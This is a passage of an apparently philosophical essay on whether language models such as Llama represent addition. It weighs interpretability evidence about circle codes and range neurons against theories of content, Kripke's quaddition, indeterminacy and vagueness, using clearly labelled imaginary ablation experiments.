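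Testing the map on new cases is a more promising response. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, IIA was low, which suggests that the map had learned facts about particular names instead of finding a general mechanism in the model. Researchers could run the same test for addition by training a map without any sums in which X + Y = 12, then checking whether swapping in 3 + 9 still gives 20. A map that had found an ordered number code would probably pass, while one that had memorized what to do with each partial sum would have learned nothing about 12. Pîslar and colleagues trained each alignment on 256,000 examples built from only 1,000 sums, which almost certainly included every partial sum, so their scores do not show whether the alignments generalize to new ones.

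### Checking the scores against known explanations

An explanation can have a high IIA and still be wrong, even with a reasonable map. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested more than thirty measures on ten systems whose explanations are already known. The systems included a gas, a population of predators and prey, a simulated processor, and a small transformer whose weights came from a compiler instead of training. For each system, they prepared a correct explanation and several incorrect ones. Measures based on causal abstraction were the most reliable at telling them apart, ahead of those based on matching outputs or similar geometry.

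The researchers also planted six subtle faults in simple causal models. IIA detected two of them. It missed the other four partly because it compares only outputs, so an explanation with wrong intermediate steps can still have a perfect score.

Méloux and colleagues propose a measure, the causal abstraction error, that detected all six faults. Like IIA, it compares a system with a causal model under many interventions, but it measures how much the two differ, can compare intermediate variables, and allows interventions on several variables at once. It also disturbs the parts of the system that the explanation treats as irrelevant. If the disturbance changes the result, the explanation is missing something that matters. Without this check, the measure missed two faults.

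This check would be useful for arithmetic, where accounts of a network usually pick out a small share of its neurons. For example, an account of Llama's layer 18 that mentions only its 28 addition neurons leaves out neurons that matter, since switching off the others also lowered accuracy.

For most of the ten systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a wrong explanation. The number needed is roughly proportional to 1/*p*, where *p* is the share of cases on which the explanation fails, so rare errors take longer to find. An explanation that treats Llama3-8B as adding perfectly would fail on about 3% of sums within the usual limits, and a researcher testing sums at random would need about 100 to have a 95% chance of finding a failure.

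None of the ten systems is a trained language model. They were also chosen because each has a clean high-level explanation, which a network that adds by partial heuristics may not have. The tests show that the causal abstraction error can distinguish good explanations from bad ones in systems like these. They give little guidance on what to conclude when the best available explanation of a network is only partly right.

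The new measure also takes the map between the system and the causal model as given. Méloux and colleagues accept that a sufficiently complicated map could still pass. A low error is therefore good evidence of addition in the network only if there is independent reason to think that the map itself is not performing the addition.

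## Whether partial correspondence explains success and allows for error

With a flexible enough map, a researcher can find addition in a network that does not add, but the network does not use that map when it answers 88 + 79. Philosophers who base content on structure therefore ask which correspondences the system uses. In Shea's account, a match between relations among states and relations among things is exploitable if later processing responds systematically to the relation among the states, and if the relation among the things matters to what the system achieves. The match gives the states content if it also directly explains the system's success.

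"Systematically" means that processing treats the same relation in the same way wherever it occurs. If a turn of 36 degrees adds 1 at one place on a circle of last digits, it should add 1 everywhere on that circle. "Directly" excludes correspondences that explain success only through another correspondence. Even if the co-activation of a rat's place cells matched differences in light more closely than it matched distances, it would still represent distances, because differences in light could explain the rat's choice of routes only by varying with distance.

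Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, interpret the explanation as causal. They treat the degree of similarity between a representation and its target as one variable and the degree of success as another. Similarity causes success if changing the similarity, and nothing else, would change the success. They imagine researchers distorting the map in a rat's hippocampus and measuring how much worse the rat becomes at finding food in a familiar maze.

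Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the map's structure determines what the rat does, but not whether it succeeds. If someone altered the maze to fit the distorted map, the rat would find the food again. This is their reply to a critic who could object that only the map's structure has a causal role, and not its similarity to the maze. The same reply works for arithmetic. Suppose researchers turn a network's last-digit result by one mark, so that it answers 168 to 88 + 79. It now fails at addition, but it would do very well at a task where the correct answer is the number after the sum.

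### Damaging the match by steps

Researchers could test whether a network that adds by partial heuristics exploits the arrangement of its number states. They would distort the arrangement a little at a time and record which sums go wrong after each step. If the network exploits the arrangement, accuracy should fall as the arrangement matches the numbers less closely, and the errors should occur on sums that depend on the distorted part.

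Suppose a network stores last digits as ten marks on a circle and adds two digits by adding their angles. Researchers then swap the marks for 7 and 8, in both the inputs and the result, but leave the adding step alone. Now 3 + 4 comes out as 8, because the mark that stood for 7 now stands for 8, while 7 + 8 still gives 5. The swap should produce wrong answers for 42 of the hundred pairs of last digits. Errors on exactly those pairs would be strong evidence that the network uses the order of the marks.

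A gradual fall in average accuracy would be much weaker evidence. Nearly any kind of damage lowers accuracy, so researchers also need a comparison in which they move the activations just as far without disturbing the arrangement. The answer to a single sum stays right until another token's logit exceeds the correct token's, so a sum supported by several heuristics may stay correct for many steps and then suddenly fail. The average can still fall smoothly because different sums fail at different steps.

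In a patchwork of heuristics, distorting different states should also produce different kinds of errors. Distorting the last-digit states should produce near misses such as 168 for 167, while distorting the range neurons should produce answers with the right last digit but the wrong size, such as 157. The network should still correctly answer sums that rely on neither. If that happened, each partial match would explain the network's success on only some sums.

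Existing ablations test part of this. Switching off heuristic neurons in Llama3-8B reduced accuracy more on sums that fit those neurons' rules than on other sums, so the errors fell roughly where the neurons' labels would lead us to expect. But Nikankin and colleagues designed these experiments to find out which neurons matter. Switching a neuron off removes its contribution without changing how the remaining states are arranged, and it would cause the same kind of errors in a collection of unrelated rules. The swaps in Llama's layer 18 show that later layers respond to positions on the circles, but each swap replaces one well-placed state with another, so it doesn't show what happens as the match gets worse.

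The copy of Llama that Todd and colleagues trained towards perfect circles is closer to what the test requires, because its match improved. But the cleaner circles seem to explain little of that copy's gain in accuracy. The match may still matter, because Gładziejewski and Miłkowski expect similarity to help only within a certain range, since a more exact map takes more resources to build and use. Once a network can reliably distinguish 167 from 168, cleaner circles may not improve its accuracy further.

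### Coincidence, word statistics and numerals

Williams gives two warnings about matches between a language model's states and the world, and both apply to numbers too. The match could be a coincidence, as it would be if distances among activity patterns in a frog's brain happened to mirror distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. It could also depend on a further structure, such as the statistics of words.

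The circles in Llama are unlikely to be a coincidence, because changing a position on them changes the answer as arithmetic predicts. Dependence on a further structure is harder to rule out, partly because it is unclear what counts as success for a language model. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but would correctly predict how people will continue the sentence.

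Williams argues that a model's training determines which standard applies. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which rewards probable continuations whether or not they are true. Many developers then train it further on people's ratings of its answers. If the raters prefer true answers, truth also helps shape the model. By this standard, a model trained only in the first way succeeds when it continues "2 + 2 =" with 5 in an essay about Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

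Such a model may still represent more than text because, as Williams points out, it could work out the true answer as a step towards the probable one. To imitate a pupil who forgets to carry, for instance, it might compute the correct sum and then subtract 10. The task alone does not determine which match the model exploits, so Williams wants researchers to strengthen and weaken the rival matches separately.

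Williams finds part of such an experiment in work on geography by Chen and colleagues. They pushed two language models' activations for city names towards or away from the positions that fitted the cities' actual coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the country a city is in, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. Williams's first reservation is that the models had learned only to predict missing or following words, so the researchers should have measured success by the probability of an answer instead of its truth. The second is that they tested only the match with real space and not a rival match with patterns of words.

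For numbers, the equivalent experiment could separate numerical structure from some facts about text. Round numbers such as 100 are more common in writing than their neighbours, and 100 looks more like 200 than like 99. Researchers could bring a model's states closer to the numerical structure or to these textual patterns and see which change helps it more with sums. But as Williams notes, the method works only where the rival structures differ, so it cannot separate numbers under addition from numerals combined by the column method. To separate those, researchers would have to look at what the model uses the result for, as when Llama turns 14 into February.

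### Range neurons as detectors

Some philosophers contrast structural representations with detectors, which respond to a condition and trigger a suitable reaction. A standard example is a thermostat with a metal strip that bends as the room warms. The strip's shapes have the same order as the temperatures, but Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that this order is irrelevant. An engineer could rebuild the strip so that its shape at 33°C was closer to its shape at 17°C than to its shape at 34°C. The thermostat would work as before, as long as each shape still switched the furnace correctly.

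In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga applies a similar test to a cricket cell that detects bats. Suppose the cell normally fires 50 times faster when it picks up a bat's ultrasound than when it does not. If a drug raised this to 100 times and the cell still triggered escape at the right moments, the cricket would be just as safe. The relation between the two firing rates therefore does not help explain the cricket's success.

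By this test, the neuron for results between 150 and 180 is a detector. If an engineer doubled its activation and halved its output weights, the model would give the same answers. The neuron contributes to correct answers by being active for the right sums and raising the scores of the right numerals.

Depending on a relation between the two operands isn't enough to make the range neuron a structural representation. Shea gives the example of a brain signal that depends on the difference between the directions in which the two eyes point. The signal indicates how far away an object is, but it does not represent a relation between the eyes, even though the brain obtains it by comparing them. The range neuron likewise combines information about two operands to indicate something about their result.

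A whole group of states is harder to classify. Shea does not count a match as exploited if it consists only of separate reactions to separate states, as in a look-up table. He requires a relation among the states that exists independently of how later processing reacts to them. This requirement matters for last digits. If the network in the earlier example used a memorized table, the positions of the states would not matter, and an engineer who swapped 7 and 8 could repair the damage by correcting 42 entries one at a time. That repair is not available in a network that adds turns, because it has no separate entries to correct.

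Exactness is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correspondence to be exploited. A perfect table of last digits preserves addition modulo 10 exactly, but on Shea's account it does not give its states content through structure. A slightly noisy circle can give its states content this way, even though its match is inexact. The table's states may still have content, since Shea also allows content to come from correlations that a system uses.

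Range neurons are more like the table if each one only raises the scores of its own numerals. They are more like the circle if together they move a position on a slow wave that later layers read. The evidence from Llama doesn't yet show which they do.

Critics of the distinction include the philosophers Nirshberg and Shapiro, who hold that detectors and structural representations differ only in degree. The thermostat's strip, for example, matches temperatures in structure, and it would not work if its shapes had no regular relation to them. Artiga thinks the two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by "using" a structure. Detectors qualify as structural representations if the match only has to explain how the system uses each state, but the cricket's cell does not qualify if the system must also use the relations among its states.

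Artiga adds conditions, such as performing several mathematical operations on the states or using them without current input from the environment, as a rat does when it plans a route. These exclude more detectors, but Artiga doubts that they rescue the structural view. The added conditions, rather than the structural match, may be the main reason a mechanism looks representational. They also need not occur together. An animal's internal clock can keep time for days without daylight, although it might be only a detector of the time of day.

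This criticism is aimed at the claim that structural representations are a special kind of representation. It is less damaging to the claim that a match helps to explain success, which Artiga accepts. The second claim is the one that matters for a patchwork of heuristics, and it can be true of some groups of neurons and false of others.

### Quaddition

*Visual Perception and the Emergence of Minimal Representation* argues that structural representations cannot misrepresent on their own, because they either work or do not. An error requires a task in which the accuracy of the match matters.

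The philosopher Saul Kripke raised the best-known version of the difficulty in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57, and defines an operation called quaddition:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

A person asked for 68 + 57 answers 125. A sceptic suggests that the person has always meant "quus" by "plus", and that the answer should be 5. All the person's past answers fit quaddition as well as addition. Kripke argues that the person's disposition to answer 125 does not refute the sceptic, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry. If a person's dispositions defined the operation, those mistakes would be correct answers.

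With a network, researchers can write such an operation down in full. Suppose a model answers all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and is wrong on exactly a tenth of them. Whenever the second number ends in 7, its answer is 10 too high, so it answers 175 to 88 + 77. Its answers match the following operation perfectly:

q(a, b) = a + b + 10 if b ends in 7, and a + b otherwise.

If content is whatever the structure matches best, the model represents *q* and never makes a mistake.

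### Two accounts of the wrong tenth

Cummins accepts that the states fit *q* and attributes the mistake to how they are used. In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), he distinguishes what a state represents from its target, which is what the system is supposed to represent on that occasion. One of his examples is a driverless car whose steering follows a pin running along a slot in a card. The car gets through a maze if the slot has the same turns. In a different maze it hits the walls. The card still matches the first maze, so the error lies in using it for the second.

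On this account, the model represents *q* and uses it for addition, which gives the right answer on 9,000 sums and the wrong answer on the other 1,000. This explains both the successes and the failures, and lets us describe the model as 90% accurate without adjusting the content of its states to fit the task. But the structure does not determine that addition is the target, so something else has to, presumably the function of the mechanism that uses the states. The content is also unstable, because if further training corrected a single sum, the model would represent a slightly different operation instead of *q*.

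Shea uses function to determine the content itself. A task function is, roughly, an outcome that a system produces reliably in varied circumstances and that evolution, learning or design has favoured. In a reply to critics, Shea proposes that task functions determine which outputs count as successes, at least in many central cases in cognitive science. If the model's training text contained many sums with correct answers, training made 165 more probable after "88 + 77 =" and 175 less probable, so 165 counts as a success and 175 as a failure.

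Shea's test for content then counts against *q*. The test favours the match that would most increase success if improved and most reduce it if weakened. If researchers corrected 500 of the 1,000 wrong answers, the model's accuracy at addition would rise from 90% to 95%, while its agreement with *q* would fall from 100% to 95%. Shea says that the most accurate match need not be the one that gives the content. For example, many animals flee from noises that are usually harmless, but the behaviour persists because of the few occasions when a predator is there.

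Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, require more than a history of feedback. They hold that the degree of similarity between structures provides a standard of accuracy, and that a representational mechanism has to respond to whether its information meets that standard, for example by comparing several sources. A network that only adds up the scores from its heuristics doesn't obviously do this. When the heuristics conflict, some answer still gets the highest score, and the network need not detect the conflict. A model that writes out its working could compare two results and correct one. By this stricter requirement, the model that is wrong on a tenth of sums might not represent anything when it answers in one step, even though people can easily identify its mistakes.

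Shea's account has trouble with sums that training never covered. If the training text contained no sums in which the second number ended in 7, addition and *q* would agree on every sum for which the model received feedback, and the quaddition problem would return. A defender could reply that the people who wrote the text were adding, not computing *q*. That may be enough for someone who only wants to explain the content of networks, but it takes for granted the content of people's thoughts, which Kripke's sceptic also questions.

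The mechanism offers a better reply in some cases. If one process of adding turns produces every last digit, and the extra 10 comes from noise at a later stage, then the parts that handled 88 + 77 had already received feedback on other sums, so there is a standard they fell short of. But if a separate group of neurons handles numbers ending in 7, and training never adjusted those neurons on sums, they have no past success at addition to fall short of. Both situations could occur in the same network, so whether 175 is a mistake by the network's own standard could depend on which neurons produced it.

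## Imprecise, indeterminate, vague or absent content

Suppose a model answers all one million sums of two numbers from 0 to 999 correctly, and that 10,000 heuristic neurons do the adding. Researchers switch off ten of these neurons at random, test the model on every sum, and repeat until all are off. The model then gives the same answer to every prompt. Even if that answer is 999, the most common sum, the model is right only 0.1% of the time. Nobody has run this experiment and the figures below are imaginary, but real models make similar kinds of errors.

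| Neurons switched off | Right answers | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | None |
| 1,000 | 100% | None, but the right answer wins by less |
| 3,000 | 97% | Off by exactly 10 |
| 6,000 | 40% | Off by a few tens, usually with the right last digit |
| 9,000 | 2% | Off by hundreds |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | The same answer to every sum |

If any network represents sums, this one does before the damage and no longer does once all the neurons are off. For the stages in between, we could say that it has many small contents and no large one, that it has a single coarse content, that it has several rival contents, or that it is a borderline case of having content. We could also deny that it ever represented numbers.

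Accuracy is a poor guide to which of these is right. Suppose researchers switch off every neuron that carries information about the size of the sum but leave the last-digit neurons alone. The model must then guess among roughly 200 sums with the right last digit, so it is right about 0.5% of the time, yet its last-digit states still preserve addition modulo 10 exactly. If researchers instead switch off the last-digit neurons and leave an estimate that narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, the model is right 10% of the time, although ranges do not preserve addition.

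### Many small contents

Perhaps each neuron has a definite, modest content, such as "the result is between 150 and 180", and the network has no content beyond these. Damage would then remove some of these contents without making the rest less definite. This position is a reconstruction, but two accounts of language models give it some support.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel with little central control. They compare its output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. In one of their examples, addition, separate mechanisms estimate the size of a sum and compute its remainders. They do not conclude that such a model understands nothing. People use shortcuts too, although they can also override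 them and look for a few principles that cover many cases. The mixture makes it harder to tell whether a model understands, because a right answer can come from a principle, from shortcuts or from both.

Their clearest case of a principle is a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113. It first memorized its training examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, it also became nearly perfect on sums it had never seen. It had learned to add numbers as angles on five circles, with the angle growing at a different rate on each circle, and only the right answer scores highly on all five.

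Damage that left at least one circle intact would make this network's content less reliable without changing it. Because 113 is prime, each circle keeps all 113 remainders at separate points, and so preserves addition modulo 113 by itself. With only one circle left, the right answer would in principle still score highest, though by so little that slight noise could change the result. A patchwork that loses its last-digit neurons, by contrast, loses information that its range neurons cannot replace.

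Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, argues that a network can have several kinds of vehicle and several formats at once. Some states are like names, with no structural relation to what they stand for. Others have an analogue structure that mirrors something in the world, but these form a structural representation only if the network also computes with the relations among them. In the damaged model, a set of states could stay in numerical order even after the neurons that computed with that order are gone. For Mallory, the set would keep its analogue format but no longer be a structural representation. Damage can therefore change how a network represents numbers as well as how much it represents.

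Mallory previously defined these formats by partial isomorphism but now prefers homomorphism, because two states can't have the same content under an isomorphism. The imaginary model has many states with the same content, which is why it can lose its first 1,000 neurons without making a mistake.

However, small contents cannot explain every error, because a model can give a wrong answer while all its heuristic neurons respond correctly. A defender of the position has to locate the error in the printed numeral or in the function of the whole mechanism. The position also does not cover states that later layers use as the complete sum, such as the state for 14 that Llama converts to February. It fits best where the heuristics combine only in the final scores.

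### One coarse content

On another reconstruction, the model's result might have one definite content that becomes coarser as the damage increases, from "the sum is 167" to "the sum is between 150 and 180".

Coarse content is different from inaccurate content. A kitchen scale with a mark every 10 g gives coarse readings, while one with a mark every gram that reads 10 g too high gives precise but wrong readings. A model that answers 157 to 88 + 79, instead of 167, is more like the second scale, because it gives 157 a higher score than 156 or 158. Widening the content each time to include the right answer would bring back the fly-or-bee problem, since no answer would ever be wrong.

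A coarse content is more plausible when later layers respond the same way to a whole range of numbers. Researchers could test this by swapping the states for 163 and 168. If the swap never changes anything later in the network, there is little reason to include the difference between the two numbers in the content. A range neuron could pass this test at every stage of damage. The network's overall result probably could not pass it until the damage was severe, because the early errors are jumps of exactly 10 rather than a general blurring.

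Pollon (2007), in *The Measure Of Meaning*, defends a related view, on which contents are like measurements and apply to things more or less accurately. A frog's state for flies would then also apply to a bee, but less accurately, and a state for 167 would apply to a sum of 165 with a small error. The content "167" is still precise even though its fit comes in degrees, so this view supports graded accuracy better than it supports coarse content.

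### Several contents at once

*Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman, 2024) defines exactly when a state has several candidate contents. A theory of content should provide, for each content P, a condition C(P) that a state must meet to have that content. The theory is semantically indeterminate if some state meets C(P) and C(Q) for two different contents P and Q. A state that meets none of the conditions has no content, which Bergman treats as the opposite kind of failure.

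Even a theory that leaves content badly indeterminate can exclude a great deal. Bergman illustrates this with a deliberately crude theory, on which a thought represents any fact that helped to cause it. On this theory, the thought "my mother is tall" represents both that she is 180 cm tall and that the thinker is visiting her for Christmas, but not that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon.

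Whether the imaginary model's content is indeterminate depends on the condition we set for a state to represent an operation. Suppose the state must match the operation on at least 90% of sums. Even the undamaged model then represents both addition and every operation that differs from addition on at most 10% of sums, so its content was indeterminate before any neurons were switched off. If a state instead represents only the operation it matches best, the undamaged model represents addition alone, but the damaged model represents whatever operation gives its actual answers, and so never makes a mistake. Goldstein and Levinstein note in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that structure alone also leaves other candidate contents open.

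Many philosophers take indeterminacy as a reason to reject a theory of content. Bergman proposes accepting it as a real feature of some representations, provided that the theory accounts for the work we expect contents to do (theoretical adequacy) and for the contents people already attribute (extensional adequacy).

The theoretical test concerns three jobs that content does. A content should set a standard that a state can fail to meet, it should make sense of the behaviour that the state produces, and the state should carry information about what it represents. Bergman argues that several contents can share these jobs. A frog's state might represent both that a speck is passing and that an insect is passing. The state is a better sign of specks, because specks trigger it, but snapping makes more sense if an insect is passing. The two contents together explain more than either does alone,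 and a state can then be correct to some degree, and in some respects but not others.

The feature for 6 and 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku may be a similar case. It could represent both that two numbers end in 6 and 9, which activates it, and that their sum ends in 5, which makes it sensible to favour answers ending in 5. The second content must be about the particular sum the model is working on. A general truth such as "6 + 9 = 15" holds in every possible situation, so no state can make it more probable.

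Addition and its odd rivals are less compatible, because every answer the model gives is correct for some rival, so if all the rivals were allowed, no answer would be an error. Bergman considers such rivals, including Kripke's "quus", and thinks we can legitimately exclude them using an unexplained distinction between natural and unnatural resemblances. Excluding them keeps errors possible, but it brings back the problem of saying what makes a relation natural.

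The extensional test is easier to pass for hidden states than for words. Nearly everyone reads the printed "167" as the number 167, so a theory that gave the numeral several contents would fail. Researchers disagree about neurons, which some describe as range heuristics and others as parts of slow waves. Bergman suggests that observers who disagree in this way may each have noticed part of a larger set of contents, and name only one because a single content is easier to work with. An unsolved problem is that the frog's state would also count as representing the image on the frog's retina, which few theorists accept, and a network's state could likewise count as representing its own earlier activations.

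Bergman discusses teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain a state's content by what evolution or learning selected it to do. On such a theory, switching off neurons need not change the contents of the remaining states, because it does not change their history, just as a damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood. Pythia-6.9B, fully trained, gets only 30% of additions right. If researchers damaged the perfect model until it also got 30% right, its wrong answers would be failures to do what its states had once done. Many of Pythia's wrong answers would not be failures of this kind, so two models with the same accuracy could have different contents.

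### Borderline stages

If researchers switch off the model's 10,000 neurons ten at a time, it also seems that no single step could end its representation of addition. But after a thousand steps, all the neurons are off and the model gives the same answer to everything. This is a version of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

The philosopher Kit Fine and others developed supervaluationism to deal with such cases. It treats a vague word as having many acceptable precise versions. "Tall" might mean at least 179.9 cm, at least 180 cm or at least 180.1 cm. A sentence is true if it is true on all the acceptable versions, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose the acceptable versions of "represents addition" require anything from 60% to 95% of answers to be right. The model then represents addition if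 it gets 97% right, does not if it gets 40% right, and is a borderline case if it gets 80% right. It is also true that some step ends the representation, because there is such a step on every acceptable version. But the step differs between versions, so we cannot truly say of any particular step that it ends the representation.

However, the limits of 60% and 95% are themselves sharp, and nothing seems to justify 60% over 59%. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness.

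On the epistemic view, which Timothy Williamson defends, there is an exact height at which a person becomes tall, and nobody can know what it is. People's use of the word determines the boundary, but slightly different use would have put it somewhere else without anyone noticing. Someone who guessed the boundary correctly would only be lucky, so the guess would not be knowledge. In the imaginary series, the representation would end at one exact step, say the 412th. The researchers already know which neurons are off at every step, so studying the network further would not help them find it. This view preserves ordinary logic, but it is hard to see how our use of "represents" could single out the 412th step over the 413th, especially when philosophers disagree so much about how to use the word.

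As applied here, both theories concern the word "represents". A state's content could also itself be vague, as in "the sum is near 92". Bergman doubts that this makes sense if a content is the set of possible situations in which it is true, because a set normally has definite members.

In an earlier paper, *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, Bergman used vagueness as an example to make indeterminacy seem less alarming. The later paper concludes that the two are probably different phenomena. One reason is that there is no higher-order indeterminacy. Suppose a state could have either the set of contents {P, Q} or the set {Q, R}. It would then meet the conditions for P, Q and R, so its set would be {P, Q, R}, with no vagueness about which contents belong to it.

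The other reason comes from Ruth Millikan, a founder of teleosemantics. Bergman suspects that her explanation of vagueness is right. People have used "tall" successfully for heights that were close enough to a clear example for the purpose at hand, and no single distance from the example explains all these successes. So it is unclear whether "at least 180 cm" meets the condition for being the meaning of "tall". If the word were indeterminate in Bergman's sense, several precise meanings would clearly meet the condition.

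The imaginary model's content could be both indeterminate and vague. If its answers fit addition and an odd rival equally well by our theory's standard, its content is indeterminate. If our theory requires a match "close enough to explain success", and it is unclear whether 80% is close enough, it is vague whether the model represents addition. Finding a reason to reject the rival would remove the indeterminacy but not the vagueness.

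### Choosing a cut-off

A graded measure of similarity seems to need a cut-off, but any cut-off seems arbitrary because the models just above and below it are almost the same. Some philosophers would leave the word "represents" unclear. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, defend the ambiguity of "neural representation" as a sign of a science still in progress. Favela and Machery, in *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"*, mention "gene" as a concept that survives partly because it is imprecise enough for different fields to share. Leaving "represents" unclear may suit working scientists, but it doesn't tell us at which stages the model can make a mistake about a sum.

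We could avoid a cut-off by letting representation come in degrees, so that the model represents addition to degree 0.97 when 97% of its answers are right. But each wrong answer would then count both as an error about addition and as evidence that the model represents addition to a lesser degree. At degree 0.4, it is unclear whether 157 is a complete mistake about 88 + 79 or only four tenths of one. A single number also doesn't show what kind of damage has occurred. By this measure, the model that keeps only a rough estimate represents addition twenty times as well as the one that keeps an exact last digit.

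Explanatory usefulness offers another standard. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of some data than listing them item by item. The pattern can have exceptions, as long as the description is still shorter once it includes them. We can work this out for the imaginary model. Suppose there are N possible answers and a share *e* of the model's answers are wrong in no particular pattern. The description "it adds, with these exceptions" needs about

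H(e) + e·log₂(N − 1) bits per answer, where H(e) = −e·log₂(e) − (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e).

The term H(e) covers the bits needed to say which answers are wrong, and the other term covers the bits needed to say what those wrong answers are. With 1,999 possible answers, a plain list of one million answers takes about 11 million bits. The description in terms of addition takes about 0.5 million bits when 97% of answers are right and 7.5 million when 40% are right. When 2% are right, it is less than 1% shorter than the list. If we ignore the few bits needed to state the rule, the saving disappears only when the model does no better than picking answers at random.

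This cut-off is not arbitrary, but it is very generous, since a model would count as adding even if 98% of its answers were wrong. It can also favour the wrong operation. Suppose a model answers 10,000 sums and is 10 too high whenever the second number ends in 7. Describing it as adding requires a list of 1,000 exceptions, which takes about 4,700 bits, but one extra sentence is enough to describe it as computing a different operation that adds an extra 10 in those cases. Dennett accepts that different observers can reasonably rely on different patterns in the same data, but then the patterns alone do not determine which answers are mistakes.

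Last digits have a stricter mathematical limit, because a code that matches one homomorphism on more than three quarters of the digits cannot match another as well. This guarantee disappears when damage reduces the match from eight digits out of ten to seven. The difference between these neighbouring stages is real and was not chosen for convenience. But the limit marks where a rival homomorphism becomes possible, so it is a limit on determinate content. Below it, the code could still fit ordinary addition better than any rival, and the proof does not imply that the code has stopped representing digits.

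A network might also have a natural boundary of its own if its accuracy collapsed at one point. The model that learned to add modulo 113 gives a reason not to rely on this. Nanda and colleagues switched off either the adding mechanism or everything else at various points in training, and found that the mechanism had formed before accuracy on new sums jumped. Beckmann and Queloz explain that the jump came while training was removing the memorized answers. A sudden change in what a model gets right can therefore follow a gradual change in how it works. Beckmann and Queloz also report a mechanism that handles logical form correctly but has little effect on the answer because other mechanisms outweigh it. A damaged model could likewise contain a working mechanism for addition and still answer most sums wrongly.

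### Nothing numerical

All these attempts to find the last stage at which the model represents addition assume that the undamaged model represents it. The philosopher Frances Egan would reject that assumption. In Bergman's summary, Egan holds that researchers attribute contents as a practical tool for understanding a system, and that these attributions do not describe an objective fact about it. Researchers could then call a neuron a detector of results between 150 and 180 at any stage where doing so helped them, and the question of when the label stopped being true would not arise.

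According to Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, John Krakauer and William Ramsey make a related argument that neuroscientists could explain and predict just as much by calling neural states "causal mediators", without saying that the states represent anything. They want a higher standard of evidence for representation, which could depend on how later computations use a state. Much of the evidence about heuristic neurons can also be described without saying that the neurons represent anything. A neuron is active for certain prompts and raises the logits of certain tokens, and ablation shows that the answers depend on it.

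Ramsey has also complained that neuroscientists call single neurons representations when those neurons fail the usual criteria, such as having a determinate content. *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) replies that without such talk, researchers would have no convenient way to justify looking at distant causes, such as a face, and ignoring the causes in between. Similarly, researchers describing Llama's layer 18 could either list the activations that lead to a state or say that it is the state for 14.

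The number is more than a convenient summary if it predicts what happens in new cases. In the intact Llama, "14" often does this when researchers copy that state from a plain sum into a question about months. Researchers can test such predictions without first settling what representation is. After enough damage the predictions would fail, and "14" would be a poor label even by Egan's practical standard. A critic who thinks numbers are only a convenience for the observer still has to explain why the label is so much more convenient before the damage than after it.
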